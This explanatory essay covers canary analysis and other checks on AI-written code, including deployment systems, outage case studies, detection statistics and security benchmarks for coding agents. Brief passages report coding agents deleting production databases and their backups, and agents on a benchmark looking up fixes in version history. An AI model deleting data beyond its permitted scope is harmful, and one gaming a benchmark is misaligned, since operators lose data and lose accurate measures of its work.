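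Meta's counterpart is the Service Health Checker, which KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*. Every change to code or configuration has to pass it on the way into production. A change typically goes first to a test environment that receives copies of real requests, then to a few servers or a small region, and then to larger parts of the service. At each step, the Health Checker runs a set of checks, and each check has three parts:

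- **A metric query** specifies what to measure, such as the share of requests that fail. It contains placeholders for the servers, which the deployment system fills in at each step, so the same query works for a handful of servers or a whole region.
- **Thresholds** turn the measurements into a pass or a fail. They can be fixed limits or comparisons with servers that still run the old version. They can also tolerate a certain share of bad data points and specify what happens if data is missing.
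- **A rule for the rollout phases** determines when the check runs. Its author might skip the smallest canary, where there is too little data for a conclusion, or the test environment, where traffic is too sparse.

In the researchers' example, a service must keep its processor and memory use below 90% and its rate of failed requests at no more than 1%. A query covering the whole service would return an error rate of 1% for the crashing bill-splitter, which would just pass. The placeholders restrict the query to the canary's servers, where the rate is 20%, so the check fails. Most of Meta's deployment systems then roll the change back automatically, while some pause and call an engineer.

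Fixed limits work for such gross failures, but KL and colleagues find comparisons more useful for slow or traffic-dependent regressions, for the same reason that a simultaneous control is better than a before-and-after comparison. Each new service starts with a default set of checks, which most teams never change. The Health Checker can automatically run the checks of services that depend on the one being changed, because a release can cause failures in software that the releasing team doesn't monitor.

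Google's and Meta's systems both compare changed servers with unchanged ones and produce a clear verdict. KL and colleagues name two additions in Meta's system, the rule for rollout phases and a record of how often each check raises false alarms or misses real problems. Google's system can learn what counts as normal from earlier releases, whereas Meta's relies mainly on thresholds that people set. These people can test a new threshold on 30 days of past measurements before using it. Meta is trying out a machine-learning model that would recommend thresholds, but service owners cannot use it yet.

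## What canary analysis catches and misses

Every change at Meta passes earlier tests before it reaches the Health Checker, so the Health Checker catches faults that those tests missed. KL and colleagues attribute these faults to three things that a test environment reproduces badly: production load, the form of real data, and dependencies on other services. In the restaurant app, these might be a lunchtime rush, a party of 40, and a payment provider that sometimes takes ten seconds to respond.

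Google discusses two alternatives to exposing users to a canary. The first is artificial traffic, which runs a lot of code but recreates few of a live service's states, such as full caches and half-finished sessions. It can also be dangerous, since a billing system under test may charge real credit cards. The second is to copy real requests to a test system and discard its responses. The copied requests are realistic but can disturb the comparison, for example by filling a cache that both systems share.

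Gandalf monitors rollouts in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) report in *Gandalf* that it most often caught updates that didn't work with the hardware or software versions on some production machines, and components that broke others by violating their agreed interface. In one case, Gandalf stopped an update because failures had appeared in a different component. The team was sure the update hadn't caused the failures, and the release manager overrode the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, and this time the team investigated and found that the update was at fault.

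*Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, reports that CloudKitchens, which processes restaurant orders, used canaries to block more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. The most common problems in the first version of the system were crashes, programs that ran out of memory, and calls that became slower or less reliable after a change. All of these are easy to measure and affect many requests.

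### Small and rare faults

A canary needs far more traffic to detect a slight rise in errors than a large one. Suppose the control fails on a share *p*₁ of requests and the canary on a share *p*₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

requests. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. As with the confidence band, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of requests needed. The last column of this table assumes that the restaurant app's canary receives 500 requests a day:

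| Control's error rate | Canary's error rate | Requests per group | Time for the restaurant app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 20% | about 30 | 1.5 hours |
| 0.10% | 1% | about 1,060 | 2 days |
| 0.10% | 0.20% | about 23,500 | 47 days |
| 0.10% | 0.12% | about 431,000 | 2.4 years |

A service with a billion requests a day could collect 431,000 in under a minute, and the test would be worth running because the extra 0.02% amounts to 200,000 failures a day. The restaurant app could speed up the last test by sending half its traffic to the canary, but the test would still take nearly three months and expose half the customers to the new version.

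Some faults may not appear in the canary at all. If a fault strikes one request in 100,000, the chance that it occurs at least once among 50,000 canary requests is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

Suppose a fault affects one request in 100,000 and the canary serves 50,000 requests. Even if the fault occurs, it will usually add one failure to the 50 or so that a 0.1% error rate produces anyway, which is too small a difference to detect by comparing error rates. By the rule of three, the canary needs about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance that the fault occurs at least once.

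Sorting failures by kind helps to detect faults, because a new kind of error stands out sooner than a slight rise in the total number of failures. Gandalf removes details such as machine names from error messages, groups similar messages, and compares each group with a forecast based on the previous 30 days. This method can only catch faults that produce a recognisable error.

### Wrong answers that look healthy

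If the restaurant app never passes zero people to the bill-splitting function, the function never crashes. It returns a bill that is too low as quickly as a correct one, and the server records a success. The canary's error rate and response times match the control's, so the release passes. More traffic wouldn't reveal the error, because none of the measurements depends on whether the bill is correct.

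The company can detect the fault by measuring the percentage of bills whose shares add up to the total. This should always be 100%, so one wrong bill is enough to stop the release, and the company needs no control or statistical test. If real bills resemble the random ones used earlier, about 79% of them trigger the fault, and the check would fail within the first few bills. Property-based testing uses the same rule, but here customers supply the inputs. A team that has thought of the rule should therefore also check it before release, when a wrong bill doesn't affect any customers.

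Google also mentions comparing the responses of a system that receives copied requests with those of the live version. This is differential testing with real inputs, and it works only if an older version exists.

Dauginis and Chen describe two other kinds of fault that their first canary system could miss. If a developer accidentally deleted an *endpoint*, an address where a service accepts requests, the canary had no measurements for it to compare with the control's. The system also couldn't distinguish an accidental deletion from a deliberate one. The other kind of fault is an incompatible change to the format of stored data. After one such change, only the canary could read the new format, so it had fewer errors than the control and looked like an improvement, even though it was causing the control's errors.

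CloudKitchens now also tracks important operations from start to finish across its services, measuring how many succeed and how long they take. This can expose a missing endpoint or an incompatible format, because orders stop going through. It doesn't catch an order that is one cent short, because that order still goes through.

### Failures that come later

A canary can only catch faults that appear while it is running. Li and colleagues report that most catastrophic problems in Azure appear within the first hour, but in one rollout the first signs of trouble came more than 32 hours after deployment. Gandalf therefore runs two analyses. The fast one looks at the hour before and after each deployment and takes about five minutes, while the slower one covers 30 days of data and takes about three hours.

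Delay also makes it harder to find the cause. One faulty update deleted an important folder, but nothing failed until a customer installed a different update that used the folder. Gandalf then wrongly identified the customer's update as the cause.

Neither analysis runs long enough to catch a defect that first causes harm after three months. On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes in an outage that lasted almost 24 hours. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) reports that the cause was a fix to the service's gateway servers, and that the fix had been in use for more than three months without any observed harm. Microsoft's final incident report (2026) explains that the defect made servers unresponsive under heavy load, which built up because maintenance had reduced capacity,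 traffic from Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considered even this combination to be within normal operating limits.

The service then redirected users from the failed servers to the remaining ones and overloaded those too. More than 80% of the gateways had stopped responding within two hours, according to Woodruff's *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (2026), which draws on Microsoft's preliminary report. Rollback and staged release did not help because the change was months old.

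A longer canary in July would probably also have passed, since the load needed to trigger the defect did not occur until November. Deliberately overloading a few canary servers might have exposed it, but the result would have depended on which servers were chosen. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that newer production servers were more vulnerable than those in Microsoft's test labs.

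### Damage that rollback cannot undo

Rollback restores the old program but doesn't reverse what the new one has done. If the canary has split 300 bills, the company still has to find the ones that were short and decide who pays. It can't take back a leaked customer record. A change to a data format can make rollback harmful, because the old version may be unable to read records the canary wrote. A small canary limits how many customers suffer such damage, but a single request could destroy a shared database.

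Coding agents can also do damage without releasing anything. Woodruff recounts two cases in which an agent with access to production deleted a company's database, one in July 2025 and one in April 2026. In the second case, the agent also deleted the backups, and the whole deletion took nine seconds. Canary analysis doesn't apply to such actions, so a company has to prevent them by restricting what an agent can access.

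### Changes that go around the canary

Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, had a gradual release system in December 2025, but not every change went through it. Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025) describes two changes made on the same morning, only one of which was released gradually.

To protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a tool for building websites, the company's firewall had to inspect larger requests. Engineers began using the gradual system to raise a memory limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, then noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support the new limit. Because customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, they switched it off through the global configuration system, which sends a change to every server within seconds.

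Switching off the tool meant disabling a rule that tells the firewall to run another set of rules. Nobody had disabled a rule of this type before, and the older version of Cloudflare's software had for years contained a bug in the code that handled this case. The software skipped the rule correctly but then tried to read the results the rule would have produced. Those results didn't exist, so the program returned an error to the visitor.

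Engineers made the change at 08:47, and by 08:48 it had reached the whole network. Automatic alerts went off at 08:50, but the service did not fully recover until 09:12. The failure affected customers accounting for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. Detection was fast and almost every request to an affected website failed, so a canary would easily have caught this fault. If the change had first gone to servers handling 1% of traffic, it would have disrupted roughly 0.28% of Cloudflare's traffic.

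An unrelated configuration change had caused a similar but longer outage two weeks earlier, and Cloudflare was already working on gradual configuration rollouts when the second outage happened. In a 2026 follow-up, Cloudflare reports that most internal configuration changes now roll out in steps, with health checks and automatic rollback.

An outage at Google in June 2025 shows how a change can go through a staged rollout without being tested. According to the company's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), new code for checking customers' quotas went out region by region without trouble. The faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout, so the canary never reached the fault. Later, someone added a policy with blank fields. The data spread around the world within seconds, and the program crashed repeatedly in every region when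 the new code tried to use the blank fields.

In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google blames the lack of a feature flag, a switch that turns on new behaviour separately from installing the code. A flag would have let Google enable the new checks gradually, starting with internal projects, which it expects would have exposed the fault before customers were affected. Whatever activates the code, whether the program, a setting or a piece of data, needs to be rolled out gradually.

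### How often the verdict is right

Two ratios describe the accuracy of a canary system:

precision = faulty releases stopped / all releases stopped

recall = faulty releases stopped / all faulty releases

False alarms lower precision and misses lower recall. Precision is much easier to measure because engineers usually investigate a stopped release. To measure recall, they would have to know about every faulty release that passed, including ones whose faults nobody has noticed.

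Meta has published figures only for false alarms. KL and colleagues report that a year of work on the checks reduced the company-wide false-alarm rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers classified 500 randomly chosen failures and confirmed the lower figure, apart from an underreporting bias of 0.5%. They examined only failures, so the rate is presumably the share of failed checks that were false alarms, which would mean precision rose from 87.9% to 97.3%.

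This is a large and credible improvement, but it doesn't show that the system got better at catching faults. Looser thresholds also reduce false alarms while letting more faults through, and KL and colleagues warn against tuning checks this way. Meta records the misses for each check, but the paper gives no overall figure for missed faults.

In 2020, Li and colleagues at Microsoft reported that Gandalf had 92.4% precision and 100% recall over eight months of updates to the software on machines that host customers' virtual machines. It caught 155 critical failures in that time. Recall was 100% because no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, and smaller faults that slipped through didn't count as misses. Even for serious faults, no misses in about 155 cases would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2%, by the rule of three.

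For updates to the services that manage those machines, they report 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall. The counts they give support the first figure but not the second. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, of which 37 were right, and it missed two faults:

precision = 37 / 39 ≈ 94.9%

recall = 37 / (37 + 2) ≈ 94.9%

The published 99.8% seems to be the share of all decisions that were not misses, since there were two misses in about 1,200 deployments. That figure would be high even for a system that caught very little, because most deployments are sound. A recall of 95% is still impressive. One miss was due to incomplete logs, and the other to a component that reported a general timeout instead of a specific error.

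CloudKitchens also tracks false alarms and misses, but Dauginis and Chen don't give the rates. People label some of the releases by hand, and a language model labels the rest. Dauginis and Chen report that the system caught 82% more bad releases in the third quarter of 2025 than in the second, while the number of canary releases grew by only 28%. They attribute the increase to improvements in the system, but without the rates we can't rule out that more false alarms or more faulty code explain part of it.

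### Less time for each release

If coding agents lead a company to release more often, each canary has less time. Google gives 20 releases a day as an example of continuous deployment. Run one at a time, they leave at most

24 × 60 / 20 = 72 minutes

for each canary, and that assumes releases continue through the night and switching between them takes no time. In the restaurant app, each canary would receive about 25 requests. A fault that affects one request in ten would still appear at least once 93% of the time, but one that affects one in a hundred would appear only 22% of the time. Most of the canaries would also miss the lunchtime rush, and Google notes that performance faults typically show up only under heavy load.

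The company could put ten changes into each release and give each canary 12 hours. If each change has a 2% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, 18% of releases will be faulty. Rolling back a release also withdraws its sound changes. To find the faulty change, the team can split the changes in half and test each half in turn, but this can take up to four more canaries, and it doesn't work if two changes are harmful only in combination.

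Some companies run overlapping releases despite Google's advice. One of Cloudflare's systems started more than 50 deployments in seven days, often with several in progress at once. Each deployment begins with customers on the free plan, so a bad one should affect only a small group before the system rolls it back.

Azure had more than 300 deployments a day in 2018, and Gandalf must identify which one caused a failure. When a machine fails, Gandalf counts the failure as evidence against every component updated on it shortly before, and in favour of components updated only afterwards. Updates reach different machines at different times, so after enough failures the evidence usually points to one component. The method needs a very large number of machines. If three servers all received the same two updates within an hour, it could not tell which update caused a failure.

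Agents may not lead to more releases. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarises a study of more than 700 software firms, in which agents greatly increased how much code developers produced but not how much software companies shipped. If so, each release may contain more new code, which creates the same difficulty as bundling.

### Incidents and AI-written changes

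*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of AI-written code in production. It covers 3.52 million changes submitted at Google between April 2025 and April 2026, and uses records from Google's tools to identify which parts of a change a model produced. In C++, AI-written changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones, but developers reverted them about 0.9 times as often.

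Tran and colleagues conclude that reviewers and automatic checks catch the fatal errors. This is plausible because AI-written changes received nearly twice as many comments that the developer had to resolve before submitting. But the comparison doesn't establish that AI authorship makes code safer. Developers choose which tasks to give a model. The AI-written changes were also larger, with a median of 89 lines compared with 33 for human ones, and a larger share of their lines were new code. New code may have fewer users to notice a fault. Changes are reverted only if somebody notices a problem, so a function that silently loses cents would count as a success.

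The same study found that, over the year, the computing time used by mostly AI-written functions grew about 5% more than that of mostly human-written ones, and their memory use grew about 8% more. Canary analysis is poorly suited to catching such gradual increases because each new version becomes the control for the next. If 250 releases contributed equally to a 5% increase, each would add only 0.02%, far too little for a canary to detect. A comparison with a version from a year earlier would reveal the total.

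Studies of open-source projects also find no general increase in harmful changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' merged pull requests introduced bugs less often than people's, although the difference was statistically significant in only one of the quarters. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted commits by Claude Code 32% less often than human commits in the same projects. Both studies examined changes to source code, and most open-source projects have no live service on which to run a canary.

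Other sources point the opposite way. Woodruff cites a Faros AI analysis of about 22,000 developers in which production incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, and median review time rose about fivefold, on teams that used AI heavily. Woodruff also cites Google's 2025 DORA research, which linked AI adoption to faster but less stable delivery. Both findings are correlations. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also be growing faster or taking on riskier work, and their extra incidents may not come from AI-written code.

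Surveys are even weaker evidence. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. This figure counts organisations with at least one such outage, so it doesn't measure the rate of outages per change. A large company where models write most of the code would almost certainly be counted even if that code were safer than human-written code. Undo, which sells tools for finding the causes of failures, commissioned another survey, described in InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026).

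Individual outages don't show whether AI-written code is causing failures either. Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause of its November outage. When the *Financial Times* linked outages at Amazon's shops in March 2026 to AI-assisted changes, Amazon replied that AI-written code had caused none of them. Woodruff, who is worried about unreviewed AI code, concedes that nobody can point to a single outage it has caused. Companies have an obvious interest in denying that AI was at fault, but the outages at Microsoft, Cloudflare and Google all had kinds of causes that predate coding agents: an unusual load, a setting that skipped the staged rollout, and code that never ran during its staged rollout.

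The Google study and the Faros analysis don't necessarily contradict each other. The first counts reverts of individual changes at a company with unusually thorough checks, and the second counts incidents on teams at many companies. AI-written code might do little harm where review and testing keep up with it and more where they don't, though neither study tests this explanation.

No published study appears to measure how accurate canary analysis is for AI-written changes. The statistical test works the same way whoever wrote the code, so false alarms on sound releases should be about as common as before. The share of faults that canaries miss could change a great deal, because it depends on the kind of fault. It will rise if models write fewer programs that crash and more that return a plausible wrong answer. To find out, a company would need to record how much of each release a model wrote,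 keep the canary results, and trace later incidents back to the releases that caused them. Google already records authorship, and Meta already links canary results to later outcomes.

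## Combining the checks, and the qualities they do not measure

A team can run several checks on the same change, and a fault then reaches every user only if all of them miss it. The missing cent could do so, because most of the checks can pass the bill-splitting function:

| Check | What it examines | Where the expected behaviour comes from | When the verdict arrives | Who bears the cost of a failure | Verdict on the bill-splitter |
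|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | The program on chosen inputs | Whoever wrote each test | Seconds to minutes | The developer | Passes if every total divides evenly |
| Generated inputs | The program on many new inputs | A general rule or a second program | Seconds to a whole night | The developer | Fails within a few bills if the rule is that shares add up |
| Coverage | The tests | Nowhere | With the test results | The developer | 100% after one test |
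| Mutation score | The tests and their expected results | The tests | After many runs of the tests | The developer | 93% after one test, with a surviving mutant that points to uneven totals |
| Canary analysis | Two versions on live traffic | The old version or a fixed limit | Seconds to days, depending on traffic | Users in the canary group | Passes unless the company measures whether bills add up |

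Coverage measures only narrow properties, such as whether any test runs a given line. It has no source of expected behaviour, so it is not an executable oracle. A mutation score depends on the tests' expected results, so any mistakes in those results affect the score. Canary analysis usually misses a fault that is present in both versions being compared.

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues distinguish *debug testing*, which looks for faults so that developers can remove them, from *operational testing*, which assesses how reliable the program already is. Test suites and most test generators do debug testing. A canary is closer to operational testing, because its inputs are real requests and a fault counts in proportion to how often users encounter it.

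### How misses combine

A company can't work out the share of faults that both its tests and its canary miss from their separate miss rates alone. Suppose the tests miss 30% of faults and the canary misses 40%. If the misses are independent, both checks miss 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of faults. If the canary misses every fault that the tests miss, the figure is 30%. If the two checks never miss the same fault, it is zero.

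Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, show what else it needs to know. Some faults are harder to find than others. Let *a* be the probability that the tests miss a particular fault, and *b* the probability that the canary misses it. Even if the two misses are independent for each single fault, the share of all faults that both checks miss is

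average of *ab* = (average of *a*) × (average of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*

The covariance is positive if the faults that are hard for the tests also tend to be hard for the canary. In this invented example, half the faults cause crashes and half produce wrong answers that look healthy:

| Kind of fault | Tests miss | Canary misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
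| Wrong answers that look healthy | 50% | 75% | 37.5% |
| All faults | 30% | 40% | 19% |

Now suppose that half the faults appear only under heavy load. The tests miss 50% of these faults and the canary misses 5%. The other half are arithmetic mistakes, of which the tests miss 10% and the canary 75%. On average, the tests still miss 30% of all faults and the canary 40%, but both checks together miss only 5%.

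Littlewood and colleagues used data from an experiment on railway signalling. Computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs, 27 of them by reading the code and 36 by running tests. In one program, readers missed 44% of the faults on average and testers missed 49%. If their misses were independent, a reader and a tester together would miss 21.7%, but the rates for individual faults give 17.9%. One fault was missed by 94% of testers but only 15% of readers, and another by 81% of readers but only 28% of testers. In the other program, the combined miss rate was slightly higher than independence would imply.

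Two readers would have missed 25.3% of the faults in the first program. Repeating the same kind of check never catches more faults than it would if each repetition missed faults independently, because a fault that escaped once is probably hard for that check to catch. So if two kinds of check are about equally effective, using one of each is better than using either one twice. Eight faults per program are too few to give precise rates, but this conclusion follows from the mathematics.

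Tests and canaries tend to miss the same faults when the program returns a plausible wrong answer, when the trigger is rare in both the tests and real traffic, or when the faulty code does not run until after the rollout. The overlap can be complete if somebody left out or misread a requirement, because the code, the tests and the choice of measurements may all reflect the same mistake.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment and found such shared misunderstandings. They gave the original specification for a missile-defence program to 23 models in five coding tools and asked for versions in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 screening tests. When these programs were run on a million random inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, whereas about 115 would be expected if failures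 were independent.

One mistake caused most of the shared failures. The specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle often contains them. This mistake appeared in programs written in different languages and generated by different tools, so a team that has one agent write the code and another write the tests could get the same mistake in both.

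Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, because a vote removes mistakes that only one program makes. But the worst groups failed on 419 inputs, since two programs with the same fault outvote the third.

### Checks that can guide an agent

An agent that is still writing a program needs checks it can run repeatedly. Regehr wants them to be fast, deterministic and local, with readable output and a short counterexample for each failed proof. Agents stop some slow tools too early and wait for others that will never finish. Their instructions should give one fixed sequence of steps and explain which requirements are absolute. If two checks conflict, a formula can settle the matter, for instance by weighing speed against code size. An agent that can't find a tool may write its own replacement, so Regehr recommends watching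 it use the tools successfully several times before starting a long run.

Carlini followed similar principles in the C compiler's *test harness*, the software that runs the tests and reports the results. The harness printed at most a few lines and wrote the details to log files, putting the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so that an agent could find them with a text search.

Agents do not keep track of time and would spend hours running tests, so the harness had a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so a new failure came from a change in the code and not from a change of tests. Different agents got different samples. If 16 agents draw independent 10% samples, a given test has about an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of being in at least one of them.

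A canary is too slow and noisy to guide an agent that works by trial and error, and a result such as a 3% rise in response time seldom shows which line of code caused it. Using a canary this way would also expose customers to the agent's mistakes, so canaries are better suited to release decisions. A developer can still turn a fault that the canary caught into a test for the next agent to run.

### Datadog's pipeline

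Datadog, which sells software for monitoring live services, used agents to build two large systems and relied mainly on automated checks instead of code review. *Closing the verification loop*, by Keles, Menon and colleagues, is the company's own account of this work.

The first system, redis-rust, imitates the in-memory database Redis. The team added each check after a fault slipped past the earlier ones. They began with differential testing, comparing every response with that of a simple lookup table. This could not expose faults that depend on timing, so they added *deterministic simulation testing*, which runs the real code with a simulated clock and deliberately makes the network or disks fail. A random seed fixes the sequence of events, so an agent can replay a failure exactly. The team later added formal specifications, proofs of some properties, and Redis's own compatibility tests.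 Finally, they sent redis-rust the same workload as a real Redis cluster.

The team wrote the rules first for the second system, Helix, which passes streams of messages between programs. One rule was that every message the system has acknowledged must remain readable. A simulation took about 5 seconds, while slower checks, which explored all states of a simplified model or proved properties within fixed limits, took up to about a minute.

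The simulations caught a serious bug in code that had passed its unit tests. Helix cleared entries from its in-memory log before saving them to disk, so a disk failure at the wrong moment lost data. The team first required 500 successful simulations per component, which excludes only failure rates above about 0.6% by the rule of three. It then moved on to 10 million simulations across all components.

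People defined the rules, strengthened the simulations, set performance targets and approved changes to the architecture. In a test environment, Helix took 22 milliseconds on average to accept a message, compared with 116 for the existing system.

These results are impressive, but both systems ran in staging rather than serving customers, and Keles and colleagues do not report how many faults the checks missed. They acknowledge that a wrong or incomplete rule could create false confidence, and expect measurements from production to reveal such a rule. Those measurements would reveal only faults that change something the company measures. The conclusion that monitoring is essential also favours Datadog's own product.

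### Working code that is not secure

Suppose the restaurant app lets customers open a bill by its number, but the agent's code doesn't check that they were at that table. Customers who enter their own number get the right bill, so the tests and the canary pass. But anyone can read a stranger's bill by trying other numbers.

Two benchmarks measure how often agents leave holes like this. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, took 186 features from Python projects whose developers had once written them insecurely and later repaired them. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 tasks in seven languages from 150 real vulnerabilities. In both, an agent receives a description of what the code should do, and hidden tests then check function and security separately. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a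 similar comparison on 48 other tasks, with a much smaller gap:

| Tasks | Agent | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working solutions that are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 186 Python features | SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| 450 tasks in seven languages | Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| The same 450, with a security reminder | Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol | 87.6% | 46.2% | 47% |
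| 48 other tasks | Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2% | 86.7% | 8% |
| The same 48, with a security instruction | Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 88.8% | 87.9% | 1% |

The best model on the 450 tasks, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of them. On the Python features, newer models also still score much lower for security than for function. Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?*, a leaderboard run by a security company, gives GPT-5.4 62.6% for function and 17.3% for security on an extended version of that benchmark. Endor Labs added a safeguard because some agents looked up the fixes in the projects' version history.

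The results show that passing functional tests is very weak evidence of security where a security mistake is easy to make. They don't show that most AI-written code is vulnerable, because the two large benchmarks include only places where somebody has already made such a mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured public vulnerabilities with large fixes. They also don't show that agents write less secure code than people, because the original code fails the security tests by design.

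In one task, an agent had to write the password check for Django. When an account had no usable password, the agent's function rejected the login immediately, while a login with a username that didn't exist took longer. Both answers were correct, but an attacker could tell from the difference in timing which accounts existed.

Agents did best on memory safety, where the necessary check is usually next to the code they are writing. Across the six models that Wu and colleagues tested, 34% of attempts at these tasks produced code that was both working and secure. The figure was below 1% for tasks where the program must withhold certain information, because an agent can't work out from the code alone who should see what.

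A reminder helps, but it is unclear how much. Three of the four models that Wu and colleagues retested gained 15 to 22 percentage points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues told their agent which kind of weakness to avoid, and the share of working and secure solutions rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), detailed security requirements raised the share of working programs that withstood every attack from 65% to 86%, but the number that both worked and were secure rose only from 17 to 18 out of 28. Lack of knowledge alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that models can recognise a security principle and still fail to apply it in code.

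Wu and colleagues suggest using a second model to review the first, since different models avoid different vulnerabilities. But models often fail on the same tasks, which also limits this approach. On average, each of the six models produced working and secure code for about 21% of tasks. If their successes were independent, at least one model would have succeeded on about 76% of tasks (1 − 0.79⁶ ≈ 0.76), but the actual figure was 44%. A team would also still need a way to identify the secure version.

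Tests that replay known attacks can run automatically, and fuzzers are good at finding memory errors. Regehr points out that fuzzers may miss other defects, such as misuse of a cryptography library, and advised in March 2026 against using AI-written code where security is critical.

### Architecture and duplication

Regehr knows of no good executable oracle for a program's architecture and doubts that the existing measures of modularity would help an agent. Unnecessary complexity is just as hard to detect automatically. An agent once gave Regehr an elaborate system for coordinating parallel threads in a program that has only one thread. The system worked, so no test would have failed. Carlini dealt with such problems by assigning one agent to merge duplicate code and another to criticise the compiler's design. This relies on a model's judgement instead of a test. METR's maintainers used human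 judgement when they rejected some working patches for poor quality.

JustHTML, a Python program that parses web pages, shows how much a person may have to contribute even with an excellent test suite. Emil Stenström explains in Friendly Bit's *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents* that he chose the project because thousands of tests for HTML parsers already existed. His coding agent's first attempt passed fewer than 1% of them. When the pass rate reached about 30%, Stenström decided that each type of HTML tag should have its own handler and told the agent to restructure the code. The parser eventually passed every test, but it was three times slower than html5lib, an existing parser already considered slow.

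Stenström then threw the restructured code away and had an agent start again, using the logic of html5ever, a fast parser written in Rust. Regehr credits the manual restructuring with producing an architecture suitable for further development, but does not mention that Stenström discarded that code or that the final version borrows from html5ever's design.

He also used coverage, unusually, to decide which code to delete. He trusted the tests to include everything important, so he told the agent to remove code that no test ran. One part of the parser shrank from 786 lines to 453, and the program became faster. Deleting untested code is risky unless the tests are complete, and Stenström worried that he had removed too much. He had the agent write a fuzzer, which broke the parser. After repairs, the parser handled 3 million generated pages without crashing, although this doesn't show that it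 parsed them correctly.

Stenström reviewed the code as he committed it and corrected bad high-level decisions, but the agent wrote all of it. Willison compares Stenström's role to that of a lead architect.

JustHTML's tests didn't prevent security holes in its sanitizer, the part that removes dangerous content from pages. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5388* (2026), attackers could get scripts past the sanitizer in versions before 1.15.0, mostly when developers used special settings. The next version fixed further holes, including one where the sanitizer could miss a script tag spelled `ScRiPt` (OSV, *CVE-2026-7808*, 2026). An internal security review, not the test suite, found problems of this kind, according to GCVE's *GHSA-vrx2-77f2-ww34* (2026).

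### Adding a measure of speed

Speed is easier to check than architecture because a program can measure it. Claude's C Compiler produces slower code with all its optimisations switched on than GCC does with all of them off. Carlini had made one agent responsible for this, but Regehr suspects that the agents would have done much better with a suitable oracle. It could count the instructions that a compiled program executes and compare them with a baseline:

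slowdown = instructions with the new compiler / instructions with unoptimised GCC

If a program executes 3 million instructions when compiled with the new compiler and 2 million when compiled with GCC, its slowdown is 1.5. An agent could start with the programs with the highest slowdowns and keep a change only if the slowdown falls and every correctness test still passes. Regehr calls the expected benefit speculation, but Datadog used the same kind of loop successfully. Stenström gave agents a profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, and a benchmark of 100,000 popular web pages, but only Gemini 3 Pro made any progress.

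Adding a measure can make an unmeasured quality worse. Datadog's redis-rust used eight times as much memory as Redis, partly because it reserved 4 megabytes at startup to do well on a speed benchmark. Once the agent could see the memory measurements, it cut redis-rust's memory use by 87%, to about the same as Redis (8 × 0.13 ≈ 1).

### Does a complete specification amount to a program?

Every rule and measure a team adds makes its specification longer, which strengthens the objection that people might as well write the program themselves. Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) calls it a misconception that specification documents are simpler than code. Datadog's experience partly supports this, since Keles and colleagues estimate that writing precise rules takes two to three times the effort of writing the code. They reply that the effort is immediately worthwhile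 because every later attempt by an agent gets a clear pass or fail, but they don't compare the total time with that of ordinary development.

*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* answers that a specification describes a set of programs, and adding detail shrinks the set. A specification is sufficient once its author would be happy with any program in the set. For the bill-splitter, the two rules about the sum of the shares and the difference between them may be sufficient. They are no shorter than a correct function, but they can check any version an agent writes without anyone having to read the code.

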